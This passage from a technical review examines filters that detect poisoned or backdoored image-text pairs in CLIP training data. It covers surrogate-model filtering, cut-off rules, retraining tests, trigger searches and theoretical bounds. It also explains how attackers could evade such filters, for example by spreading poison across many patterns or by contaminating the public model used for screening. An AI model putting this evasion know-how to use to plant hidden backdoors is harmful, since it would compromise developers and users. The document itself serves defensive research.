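TraceGuard's results on individual attacks varied sharply with the choice of model, which the averages don't show. It caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison with ResNet-50 and 1% of it with ViT-B/16. For C², the attack that uses concepts as triggers in CLIP itself, it caught nothing with ResNet-50 and 99.6% with ViT-B/16. With SigLIP, a similar model from Google, it missed all of the targeted poison, although even a plain similarity filter caught that poison with the default model.

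The datasets were the same in these tests, so the headline figures depend heavily on the choice of model. This may be because TraceGuard's fixed settings happen to suit the default model, since the same thresholds can have different effects when another model spreads its embeddings differently. A newer or more accurate public model therefore doesn't necessarily score pairs better, and a developer without labelled poisoned pairs can't find out which model works.

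TraceGuard can also overlook one attack while it detects another. In a dataset with two attacks, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch backdoor poison. With four attacks in the same dataset, it caught at least 90% of each of the other three, but less than 1% of BadCLIP++.

Chen and colleagues found CASCADE less sensitive to the choice of captioning component. They replaced the ClipCap network with each of four other components, and the attack success rate after filtering was 0% every time. They tested these replacements on only four attacks, all of which use false captions.

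### Combining a public model with a suspect one

A public model and a model trained on the poisoned data make different mistakes, so comparing their predictions can help identify poisoned examples. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Li et al., 2025), or CGD, applies this idea to ordinary image classifiers. CGD combines CLIP's predictions with those of a classifier that may contain a backdoor to separate poisoned from clean data, then has the classifier unlearn the backdoor.

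If the deer with a checkerboard is instead labelled "cat", the suspect classifier, which has learned the trigger, confidently answers "cat", while CLIP answers "deer". If somebody accidentally mislabels a deer without a trigger, CLIP also disagrees with the label, but the classifier may answer "deer" too, because no repeated pattern has taught it otherwise. Comparing the two models can therefore, in principle, separate poison from honest errors, which a similarity filter can't do. It would help less with clean-label poison, because both models answer "banana" when the checkerboard is on a real picture of bananas.

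### When the public model is contaminated

All these methods assume that the public model hasn't learned the same false association. But a poisoned page that ends up in a developer's dataset may also have been in the public model's training data.

Huang and colleagues found a real example in Conceptual Captions, which researchers usually treat as clean. The dataset contains 798 copies of birthday-cake images, more than twice the number of pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. That is enough for a model to learn a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. Huang and colleagues recovered the trigger and tried it on a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-like models, and it worked in 98.9% of tests.

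If a developer used that model to filter Conceptual Captions, the cake pairs would probably look like excellent matches, because the model has learned to connect the trigger with their caption. A similarity filter would keep them for the same reason a fully trained surrogate would. CASCADE might count them as clean in its first stage, and then they would never get a p-value.

The damage would be limited to that trigger. The public model could still detect that a caption about cats doesn't match a photo of a deer. To defeat the filter, an attacker would have to get the same poison into both the public model's training data and the developer's dataset. This is harder than poisoning one, but a single web page could poison both if the two datasets came from similar crawls.

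Developers can't easily rule this out. OpenAI has never released the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP, so outsiders can't search them for repeated images or captions. Scoring the data with two public models from different sources would make a shared backdoor easier to notice, since a pair that only one of them scores highly would stand out. But TraceGuard's results with five models show that clean models often disagree too, so the developer would have to sort through many harmless disagreements.

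## Choosing how much to remove, retraining and checking the result

Whichever model scores the pairs, the developer has to choose a cut-off. Poisoned pairs are so rare in a web dataset that nearly all the pairs a filter deletes are clean, but the few poisoned pairs it misses can still affect the trained model.

### The arithmetic of rare poisons

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 230 of the 2.3 million pairs in a dataset (0.01%). The developer's filter has a recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, the averages that Li and colleagues report for TraceGuard.

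| | Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 230 | 2,299,770 |
| Removed | 226 | about 124,000 |
| Kept | 4 | about 2,176,000 |

The filter deletes about 550 clean pairs for every poisoned one. The four poisoned pairs it leaves are probably too few for a backdoor, which has to work on pictures the model has never seen. Carlini and Terzis used about 300 pairs for their backdoor, but three were sometimes enough for a targeted attack, which only has to move the embedding of one picture. The filter could therefore stop a backdoor but still allow a targeted attack. But if the attacker had divided the 230 poisoned pairs among 16 pictures, at least 12 of them would have none left.

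Real filters may do much worse at this poison rate. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard missed it at all four nonzero rates they tested below 5%.

A developer can't tell from a high AUC how many clean pairs a cut-off will remove. With the ViT, Huang and colleagues measured an AUC of 96.4% both for Cognitive Distillation on the blended picture and for SLOF on the patch. But at the cut-off that catches 95% of the poison, Cognitive Distillation removes 7% of the clean pairs (about 163,000), while SLOF removes 23% (about 527,000). AUC is calculated over every possible cut-off, including ones that no developer would use because they delete half the data.

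The false positive rate at a fixed recall is more useful, if the recall suits the attack. At 95% recall, about 12 of the 230 poisoned pairs remain, which may be few enough to stop a backdoor but not a targeted attack. At 99%, about two remain. Full recall is the strictest standard, but it is unstable because a single poisoned pair with an unusual score can determine the result. Researchers who know which pairs are poisoned can use the rate at 95% recall to compare filters, although Huang and colleagues prefer AUC because a developer can't set a cut-off that gives exactly that recall.

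### Four ways to set the cut-off

| Rule | What the developer must supply or assume | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | A share well above the poison rate | Deletes the same amount however much poison there is |
| Mixture probability | The number of curves and which one is clean | Puts difficult clean pairs with the poison |
| P-value | A reference sample of poisoned or clean pairs | Limits only one kind of error |
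| Split in the rankings | Enough poison for several rankings to agree | May split off unusual clean pairs instead |

Removing a fixed percentage of the data fails when there is more poison than the developer expected. If 20% of the data is poisoned, removing 5% can eliminate at most a quarter of the poison. Li and colleagues tried this with BadCLIP++, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% when TraceGuard chose the amount. Across five attacks, removing a fixed 5% left success rates between 59% and 100%, while TraceGuard left at most 3.2%. The ranking also matters. When they ranked examples by the average of the six features and removed as many as TraceGuard did, the attacks still succeeded between 24% and 100% of the time.

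A mixture probability adapts to the scores, but it depends on how many bell curves the developer fits. Chen and colleagues found that CASCADE's AUC was only 60% to 80% with one curve, peaked with three and declined with more. They could see the peak because they knew which pairs were poisoned. They also tested skipping the p-values and keeping only the pairs that the mixture classified as clean with high confidence. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 30.2%, about half that of the full method, because so few clean pairs remained. Even so, two of the nine attacks still worked, with BadCLIP succeeding 89% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 37%.

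A p-value's guarantee depends on the reference sample. Conformal tests usually compare each pair with known clean examples and remove it if its p-value is at or below a chosen level. At a level of 1%, such a test would delete at most about 1% of the clean pairs, or 23,000 out of 2.3 million, but there would be no guarantee about how much of the poison it would catch. CASCADE compares pairs with known poisoned examples instead, so it limits the share of poison it keeps but not the loss of clean data. Either way, the developer needs a sample known to be clean or known to be poisoned, and getting one is much of the original problem.

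TraceGuard looks for a split between examples that several rankings place near the top and the rest. This requires no estimate of the poison rate, which is why it handled 20% poison. But if it finds no clear split, it uses the top 1% as its first selection instead of removing nothing. It can also find a clear split between two kinds of clean data.

At a poison rate of 0.01%, the simplest rule, removing a fixed percentage of the data, may be the best. The 230 poisoned pairs are probably too few to form their own curve among 2.3 million scores, or to produce a visible split, unless they lie far beyond all the clean pairs. A developer who removes a fixed percentage doesn't have to detect the group, as long as the poison is near the top of the ranking and the developer can accept losing that much data.

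### Removing 10% and retraining

Huang and colleagues tested filtering and retraining with a fixed removal percentage. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each poisoned version of Conceptual Captions and removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, whose images have the most isolated embeddings. They then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining 90%, about 2.1 million pairs. The table gives the ImageNet results.

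| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Warped image | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Blended second picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
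| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

Attack success fell below 1% in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were the photo filter and the three triggers with several targets, where the backdoor still worked on one picture in ten or one in seven. Huang and colleagues describe these rates as slightly higher, but such a backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try several pictures.

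Recall doesn't explain both exceptions. For the photo filter, DAO catches 95% of the poison at a false positive rate of 0.27%, so a 10% cut should leave fewer than 115 of the 2,300 poisoned pairs. For the clean-label patch, reaching 95% recall would mean removing 11.5% of the clean pairs, so a 10% cut must leave more than 80 of about 1,600 poisoned pairs, yet the attack never succeeded. One possible reason is that the clean-label attack needs a lot of poison to work, while the model can learn the photo filter from a few dozen pairs.

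Huang and colleagues also varied how much data they removed. A 1% cut was enough to stop the patch backdoor. For the other triggers, they say in the main text that 5% is enough and in the appendix that 5% to 10% is. But the photo filter and the three triggers with several targets partly survived even a 10% cut. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to choose the percentage for the hardest case, and so delete 115,000 to 230,000 pairs instead of 23,000.

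These percentages depend on using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With the ViT and DAO, catching 95% of the poison would mean removing between 20% and 72% of the clean pairs for every attack with a visible trigger and a false caption. A 10% cut would be enough only for targeted poisoning, which would mean removing 6.8% of the clean pairs. With the ViT and the simpler k-distance, a 10% cut would also be enough for the patch, the photo filter, the warped image, the blended picture and the periodic pattern.

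### Why accuracy barely fell

Averaged over the nine attacks, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 16.6% to 16.4%. Huang and colleagues think this is because many of the removed pairs were of little use for training. They found many placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available" among the images with the highest DAO scores in the original dataset. The websites had deleted the pictures, but the dataset still had their captions. A model gains nothing by learning to match the same placeholder to unrelated captions.

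Another possible reason is that removing any 10% of the data would make little difference to a model this weak. Training a model on a random 90% of the pairs would distinguish the two explanations. If that model also scored about 16.4%, the removed pairs were no less useful than average.

Other tests mostly agree with the ImageNet result. On seven image datasets, including ImageNet, average zero-shot accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +1.0 percentage points after filtering. Huang and colleagues also used linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on a model's frozen embeddings. For the attack with three triggers and one target, average accuracy fell by 3.1 points, and accuracy on pictures of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. For the other attacks, the average fell by no more than 1.1 points. An unlucky training run is a more likely cause of the larger drop than a loss of food pictures,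 because the datasets differ only in their poison and the filter should have removed similar clean pairs from each.

Chen and colleagues report a larger drop in average ImageNet accuracy, from 58.9% without a defence to 56.1% after filtering with DAO. However, five of the nine attack success rates they give for DAO are identical to those Huang and colleagues published, although the two groups used different poison rates and trained very different models, so it is unclear how much of the comparison comes from new training runs.

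### Measuring an unknown attack

A developer can't directly measure the attack success rate after retraining the model, because they don't know which trigger to test. They can instead plant known poison in a copy of the dataset, filter the copy, train a model on what remains and test it with the planted trigger. This measures how well the filter handles that attack, but it can't show whether the dataset already contained another one.

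A developer can also search a finished model for triggers. Huang and colleagues did this for the birthday-cake images in Conceptual Captions. They started from a caption they suspected and adjusted a pattern until images carrying it had embeddings close to the caption's. They also adjusted a mask that controls where the pattern covers the image. Penalties kept the mask small and the pattern smooth. Adding the resulting pattern made their own model match 92.4% of test images to the cake caption.

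Such a search can produce a partly effective pattern even when there is no backdoor. Huang and colleagues repeated it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the caption, starting from random patterns instead of a cake image. The resulting patterns worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. A developer should therefore compare a suspected caption with several ordinary ones and repeat the search after filtering and retraining. Each search tests only one caption, so the developer could start with the captions that occur most often among the removed pairs.

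Retraining one model may not be enough to tell whether a filter worked. Li and colleagues tested the Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack that uses ordinary words as triggers, by training three models on the same unfiltered data. The attack's success rate averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With that much variation, someone who retrained only one model might have concluded that a useless filter had halved the success rate. Training three models each on the filtered data, the unfiltered data and a random sample would take nine runs, or about 900 GPU-hours at the scale of Conceptual Captions.

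### Removing the same number at random

Any filter reduces the amount of data, which might by itself weaken an attack. To test for this, Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with removing the same number of examples either at random or using ordinary measures of image-text similarity and of how close an example lies to its neighbours. They also trained models after removing all the poison and nothing else. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs, with its standard deviation.

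| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% ± 12.5 | 67.2% ± 3.5 | 88.7% ± 3.2 |
| Random | 28.4% ± 22.4 | 57.5% ± 2.6 | 88.8% ± 1.8 |
| By similarity and density | 26.8% ± 10.3 | 62.0% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.0 |
| By TraceGuard | 1.6% ± 0.3 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 4.2% ± 1.9 |
| All the poison and nothing else | 1.3% ± 0.1 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 5.6% ± 1.1 |

TraceGuard did about as well as a perfect filter. For BadCLIP, removing data at random also lowered the attack's success rate by about ten points. Without this comparison, a developer might have credited that drop to the filter.

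The same controls can help to explain a loss of accuracy. On the fine-tuning attack Shadowcast, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.0% after TraceGuard, and to 69.5% when Li and colleagues removed all the poison and kept every clean example. MP-Nav showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 88.3% before filtering, 74.5% after TraceGuard and 70.2% with only the poison removed. This suggests that the loss did not come from the clean examples that the filter deleted. The poisoned examples may have taught the models something useful as well as the false association. If so, loosening the cut-off to restore accuracy would bring back the attack.

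A developer can't remove exactly the poisoned pairs from a real dataset, but can plant poisoned pairs in a copy and remove exactly those. If accuracy falls as much after this removal as it does after filtering, false positives aren't causing the drop in accuracy.

In a single run with ToxicTextCLIP, attack success rose from 81% to 94% when Li and colleagues randomly removed as many clean examples as TraceGuard had removed examples in total. Deleting clean data might strengthen an attack by slightly raising the poison's share of the remaining data. However, the number of poisoned pairs usually matters more than their share, so removing a few per cent of the clean data shouldn't have such a large effect. Variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation.

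### Filtering a dataset without poison

An ideal filter would remove nothing from a clean dataset. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources. Li and colleagues conclude that agreement among TraceGuard's rankings isn't evidence of malicious intent. A developer whose filter removes 10% of a new dataset therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone has attacked it.

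The result for mixed sources is more relevant to web data. Each source has its own subjects and repeated phrases, so a small source among much larger ones can look like a group of poisoned examples. BadMLLM, the attack on which TraceGuard lost the most clean data, also used mixed sources, MSCOCO (everyday photographs) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays). Removing 20% of a clean dataset of 2.3 million pairs would discard 460,000 pairs.

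This check also needs a dataset that really is clean, which rules out Conceptual Captions because of its birthday-cake images. Data from known photographers or a trusted archive would be safer, but it would probably be more uniform than a web crawl, so the filter might remove less of it than of the developer's own data.

### Which clean pairs disappear

The overall false positive rate doesn't show whether a filter has removed an entire subject. Suppose 23,000 of the 2.3 million pairs (1%) are X-rays. A filter with a false positive rate of 5.4% deletes about 124,000 clean pairs, which could include every X-ray. Losing them would barely change the retrained model's accuracy on everyday photographs.

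Filters that look for isolated embeddings are especially likely to cause such losses, because a rare subject has few neighbours. SLOF and DAO reduce this problem, but they can't fully distinguish a rare subject from a trigger when both are far from everything else. Li and colleagues say that ordinary but rare examples can also receive extreme values on TraceGuard's features. They warn that uneven removal could change the mix of sources in the data, and that a deletion doesn't prove the contributor meant harm.

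A developer can look for this without knowing which pairs are poisoned. Since nearly all the removed pairs are clean, a large group's removal rate is almost the same as its false positive rate. The developer can compute the removal rate for each website, language and subject, and look at samples from the groups with the highest rates. If a filter removes 5% of the whole dataset but 60% of the captions in one language, it is probably removing them because of the language. If it removes 60% of the captions that mention bananas, the cause could be an attack on that word or an unusual set of fruit pictures, so someone should look at those pairs.

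Checking the top of the ranking by hand can be efficient. For the blended picture at a poison rate of 0.1%, DAO with ResNet-50 catches 95% of the poison at a false positive rate of 0.03%. That would put about 2,200 poisoned pairs and 700 clean ones at the top of the ranking, so most of the images a person checked first would be poisoned. For the patch at 0.01%, there would be about 220 poisoned pairs among 6,400 clean ones, or one in 30. A person might still notice a visible patch at that rate after seeing it several times.

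Accuracy tests have to cover the rare subjects too. Huang and colleagues tested their filtered models on traffic signs and types of car, but accuracy on the cars was only about 1%, with or without filtering. When accuracy is that low, the test can't show whether filtering has made the model worse at recognising the subject. The developer of a stronger model would need separate tests for the subjects that matter to its users.

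### Keeping the removed pairs for separate training

A developer could still use the removed pairs by training on their images and captions separately, as SafeCLIP does with the pairs it doesn't classify as safe. The deer photo can help the image encoder learn what pictures look like, and "An image of cat" can help the text encoder learn about captions. The pair is harmful only because it links the two. Separate training would also recover some value from the clean pairs that a filter removes by mistake, including those showing rare subjects, though the model would no longer learn from them which words describe those subjects.

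Huang and colleagues suggest combining their filter with this kind of training. They tested a related version that added image-only and text-only training on the pairs the filter kept. The success rate fell from 9.6% to 0.3% for the photo-filter attack, and from 15.0% to 0.2% for the attack using three triggers with several targets. No attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 16.4% to 17.6%, although an undefended model would probably also gain from the extra training.

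Those results don't show that the removed pairs are safe to use, because the models never trained on them. A removed set may contain hundreds of images with the same trigger, and image-only training could group them. A few poisoned pairs that the filter missed might then connect the whole group with the attacker's caption. SafeCLIP's use of nearest neighbours makes such groups less likely to form. Some attacks don't need captions. PoisonedEncoder, which Li and colleagues tested, was designed for models that learn from images alone.

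The potential gain from separate training also depends on how much the filter removes. SafeCLIP's first safe set contains only about 11% of the data, so without separate training most of the dataset would go unused at that stage. A 10% cut removes only 230,000 of 2.3 million pairs, and many of those may be placeholders. If the removal rates show no serious loss of any subject, discarding those pairs does little harm and is safer.

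## The assumptions behind surrogate filtering

A surrogate can find poison only if four main assumptions about the data and the surrogate hold. A developer can't fully check these assumptions without knowing which pairs are poisoned.

1. Most pairs are clean. This has to hold within each subject as well as overall. Suppose a dataset of 2.3 million pairs has 40 photos of a rare antelope, and an attacker adds 200 more with captions about cats. The poison rate is below 0.01%, but most of what the surrogate learns about antelopes is false, and the 40 true captions may look like the errors.
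2. The surrogate learns the ordinary relation between images and text despite the poison. This fails if training is too short or the captions are too poor. For a filter that relies on similarity, it also fails if the surrogate learns the false pairs as well as the true ones.
3. Poisoned pairs differ from clean ones in something the surrogate represents. This fails if the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the picture and the caption is true, or if the surrogate's encoder ignores the trigger.
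4. What looks suspicious to the surrogate is what would harm the final model. This fails if ordinary-looking pairs carry the attack, or if the final model can learn something that the surrogate can't.

The mathematical work on these assumptions uses models much simpler than CLIP, and some of the simplifications remove the properties that make an attack possible.

### A proof for random mismatches

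Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that a model trained on flawed pairs can help to filter them. In their setup, each image starts from r hidden numbers z, which describe its content, and each caption starts from r hidden numbers z̃. The image x is a list of d numbers and the caption x̃ a list of d̃ numbers:

$$x=Uz+\xi,\qquad \tilde x=\tilde U\tilde z+\tilde\xi$$

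U and Ũ are fixed matrices, and ξ and ξ̃ are random noise with variances 1/γ and 1/γ̃. With probability η the caption matches the image, so z̃ = z. Otherwise z̃ is a fresh random draw, as if the caption came from another image chosen at random.

The encoders are matrices too, and the similarity of a pair is the inner product of its two embeddings. With a simplified contrastive loss, training has an exact solution, obtained by averaging the products x x̃ᵀ over all pairs and keeping the r strongest directions of the resulting matrix. The error measures how far each encoder's directions are from the true ones, and an error of 0 means they match exactly.

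The filter works in three steps. It trains a teacher, which plays the part of the surrogate, on the first half of the n pairs, mismatches included. It scores the second half by the teacher's similarities and keeps the pairs above a threshold. It then trains the final model on those pairs. If D is the larger of d and d̃, the error without filtering is, up to a constant factor and smaller terms, at most

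$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{r\,D\,(1+\gamma^{-1})(1+\tilde\gamma^{-1})}{n}}$$

and the error with filtering is at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r\,D\,\text{poly}(\gamma^{-1},\tilde\gamma^{-1})}{\eta\,n}},\ \sqrt{\frac{r^3 D\,\text{poly}(\gamma^{-1},\tilde\gamma^{-1})}{n}}\right\}$$

where poly stands for a polynomial. Both bounds hold with high probability if n is at least about D(1+γ⁻¹)(1+γ̃⁻¹)/η², and the one for filtering also needs r to be at least 2. Pareek and colleagues show that the factor 1/η is unavoidable without a filter, by constructing cases with r = 1 in which the error is at least (1/η)√(max(dγ⁻¹, d̃γ̃⁻¹)/n).

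This worked example uses the sizes from their simulation (d = 10, r = 4 and 10 million pairs). The table sets the constants and noise factors to 1, so only the ratios between its numbers are meaningful.

| Share of matched pairs (η) | Without a filter | Filter, first bound | Filter, second bound | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
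| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

When only 1% of the pairs match, filtering reduces the bound by a factor of 25. The resulting bound is lower than the 0.02 for a perfect filter, which would keep only the 100,000 truly matched pairs, because the teacher's filter also keeps random captions that happen to fit their images. In the simulation, the error with filtering rose as η fell and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

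### Why the proof doesn't cover an attack

A deer photo might get a random caption about a cat, a boat or a wedding. Over many pairs, these mismatches cancel out in the average of x x̃ᵀ, so they weaken the true associations by the factor η but don't create false ones. Pareek and colleagues model mismatches as random because they think most bad captions on the web are accidents of automated collection.

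An attacker's mismatched pairs all push the model toward the same wrong association. Suppose there are only two hidden numbers, one for deer and one for cats. Suppose also that a clean dataset would give an association of 1 between deer photos and deer captions. The table shows what the teacher would learn from different mixtures.

| Bad pairs | Deer photo with deer caption | Deer photo with cat caption |
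|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1%, all deer photos with cat captions | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50%, all deer photos with cat captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a poison rate of 1%, the teacher still gives the poisoned pairs a very low score. At 50%, its scores don't distinguish the false caption from the true one. In this linear model, a surrogate can therefore resist an attack as long as most pairs are clean. CLIP is less resistant. Huang and colleagues' patch backdoor succeeded every time at a poison rate of 0.01%.

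Capacity probably explains the difference. The linear encoders have exactly r outputs, the true number of hidden concepts, and keep only the r strongest directions. They would normally discard a weak extra direction, such as a rare trigger, but CLIP has enough capacity to learn it.

The error measure also leaves out what an attacker changes, which is how the two encoders' directions are matched with each other. It only measures whether each encoder has learned the right set of directions, so a model could have zero error and still connect deer photos with cat captions. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge that the measure excludes this alignment, which zero-shot classification depends on.

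The theorem would also guarantee little improvement at the poison rates used in most attacks on CLIP. When η is 0.9999, the bound without filtering is only 0.01% higher than the bound for clean data, so filtering could barely lower it. The proof supports the idea that a surrogate can learn the ordinary relation from badly flawed data, but it isn't evidence that a filter can find a few hundred pairs chosen by an attacker.

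It also relies on keeping the teacher's training data separate from the pairs the teacher scores, which the usual surrogate filter doesn't do. Splitting the data would stop a surrogate from memorising the individual pairs it scores, but the surrogate could still learn a trigger that appears in both halves.

### Room to learn a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies how much a classifier with two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", can learn beyond what the ordinary data require. The attacker adds a trigger to examples of one class and gives them the other label. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. A backdoor attack is possible exactly when some permitted trigger produces such a set.

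If pictures have three pixels and the third is always black in ordinary data, those data don't constrain the weight that a linear classifier gives the third pixel. An attacker can make that pixel white in some mislabelled examples, and training will give it enough weight to reverse the label. In general, if the inputs have d dimensions and the ordinary data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. For a linear classifier, the capacity can fall to zero if the ordinary data fill the whole input space.

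The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifier and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with what Carlini and Terzis found when they planted 300 pairs in datasets of very different sizes.

Manoj and Blum then ask whether a developer could avoid filtering by training in a way that resists backdoors. They define the robust loss of a classifier h as the share of examples it gets wrong under the worst permitted trigger:

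$$\mathcal L(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbf 1\{h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\}$$

where 𝓕 is the set of triggers the attacker might use, together with the option of using none. In the filtering problem, the developer must delete enough poison that minimising this loss on the remaining data gives a classifier with a low robust loss on new data. In the robust learning problem, the developer may produce such a classifier by any method.

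The two problems are nearly equivalent. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good filter that keeps nearly all the clean examples yields a robust learner. Conversely, if at most a sixth is poisoned, any robust learner that can tolerate twice that share yields a filter. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis. A training method that prevents every permitted backdoor must therefore extract enough information to identify most of the harmful examples, even if it never deletes any. SafeCLIP's long training run is an informal parallel. It deleted nothing, but by the end nearly all the poison was in the bottom fifth of its ranking.

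The equivalence rests on strict assumptions. Some classifier must label all the ordinary data correctly, the poisoned examples must have false labels, and the developer must know the set of possible triggers. The final training must also minimise the robust loss, whereas a CLIP developer normally trains on the filtered data in the ordinary way. The equivalence concerns what is possible with enough data, and it extends to computing time only where the developer can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with certain linear classifiers.

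Under the same conditions, robust training can also reveal that a dataset contains poison. If the developer can't find a classifier with a low robust loss on the training data, some of the data conflicts with the assumption that triggers don't change the true label. In a small test with handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that the robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poison. But robust training requires a list of triggers to train against, and nobody can write one for a web dataset.

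### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats. The resulting pictures were unusual but plausible, and their unchanged labels were still correct. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

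An attacker may not have to change the data. Adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", because it has learned from ordinary training pictures to rely on the ball. Earlier researchers found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" on a smaller dataset. If the hats count as an attack and the tennis balls don't, the difference is who put them there and why, which the pixels and labels don't record.

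Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. They argue this by example rather than prove it, but one convincing example is enough to refute a claim that some filter works on every possible dataset.

They also identify assumptions in earlier defences for image classifiers, and most have a counterpart among the filters for image-text data. SLOF and DAO assume that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones in the embedding space, so an attacker can try to make their embeddings similar. Cognitive Distillation and BYE rely on the trigger's form, which an attacker can change. Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones. Similarity filters make a related assumption, that the poisoned captions are false, and clean-label poison violates both. Some defences certify that no small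 group of examples can change the result, but they assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, and many rare features matter in real datasets.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is then

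$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve a model's answers about that breed, while one more picture containing grass changes very little. An effective trigger must be strong at some value of k, because it has no effect on the model when k is zero but controls the output once all the poisoned examples are included. If another feature with the same number of examples is stronger, it would make a better trigger.

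If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and a linear formula accurately predicts how each training example affects the outputs, an exact search would return precisely the poisoned examples. An exact search is too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate one. They tested it in eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random subsets for each setting. The search's scores had AUCs between 74% and 96%. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one setting) and retrained, accuracy on triggered pictures was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones.

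They also checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of at least 97% in seven settings, but only 61% in the eighth, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Each model in that setting had trained on about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding one more made no difference because the model had already learned the trigger completely. When they trained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the AUC rose to 99%. The estimated strength of the same trigger could therefore vary with how much of the poison the models had trained on.

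This method isn't practical for CLIP. Training 100,000 models on halves of Conceptual Captions would take about 5 million GPU-hours, if training on half the data takes half the time.

Manoj and Blum's result suggests that robust training doesn't avoid the problem of identifying the poison, and Khaddaj and colleagues' examples show that identifying it requires an assumption about the data or the attack. These results don't conflict, because Manoj and Blum assume the developer knows the possible triggers. They also don't amount to a proof about CLIP, since Manoj and Blum's result concerns two-label classifiers and Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples. Still, a claim to filter any poison from any dataset without assumptions is not credible.

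A developer may not need to know whether a feature is malicious. The birthday-cake images in Conceptual Captions produced a working trigger that nobody seems to have planted, and removing them would be sensible whatever their origin. But removing every image of a tennis ball would stop the model from learning what a tennis ball is. The developer has to decide which associations the model should learn, and can't do that from a suspicion score alone.

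### Must an effective attack leave a pattern?

Li and colleagues offer a partial reply in their analysis for TraceGuard. An attacker can disguise each pair, they argue, but the pairs must still change the model together. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If J₀ is its value after training on the clean data alone, and J₁ its value after training on the clean data and the poison together, the attack succeeds when the difference is at least some positive amount κ:

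$$\Delta J=J_1-J_0\ge\kappa$$

A first-order approximation treats the total effect of the poison as a sum of separate contributions. Li and colleagues group these by the patterns that several poisoned pairs share, such as a checkerboard or a link between deer and cats:

$$\Delta J=R+\varepsilon\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}I(z)$$

Here ε is the poison rate, 𝒵 is the set of shared patterns, and I(z) combines the share of poisoned pairs that carry pattern z with their average effect on J. The remainder R contains everything else: interactions between pairs, the error of the approximation, and effects that belong to no shared pattern. If |R| is smaller than κ, the patterns must supply the difference. The largest contribution is at least as large as the average one, so

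$$\max_{z\in\mathcal Z} I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\varepsilon\,|\mathcal Z|}>0$$

If success requires an increase of 0.5 and the remainder is at most 0.1, the shared patterns must together add at least 0.4. A single pattern would have to add all of that, but if there are 100, the strongest might add only 0.004. An attacker can thus make each pattern harder to notice by using many of them.

The next step asks what makes a contribution large. Each training example has a gradient, which determines how training on that example changes the model's weights. For a linear layer inside the model, the gradient of example i is the product of the layer's input h_i and the gradient δ_i at its output. If m poisoned examples carry the pattern, the length of their average gradient satisfies

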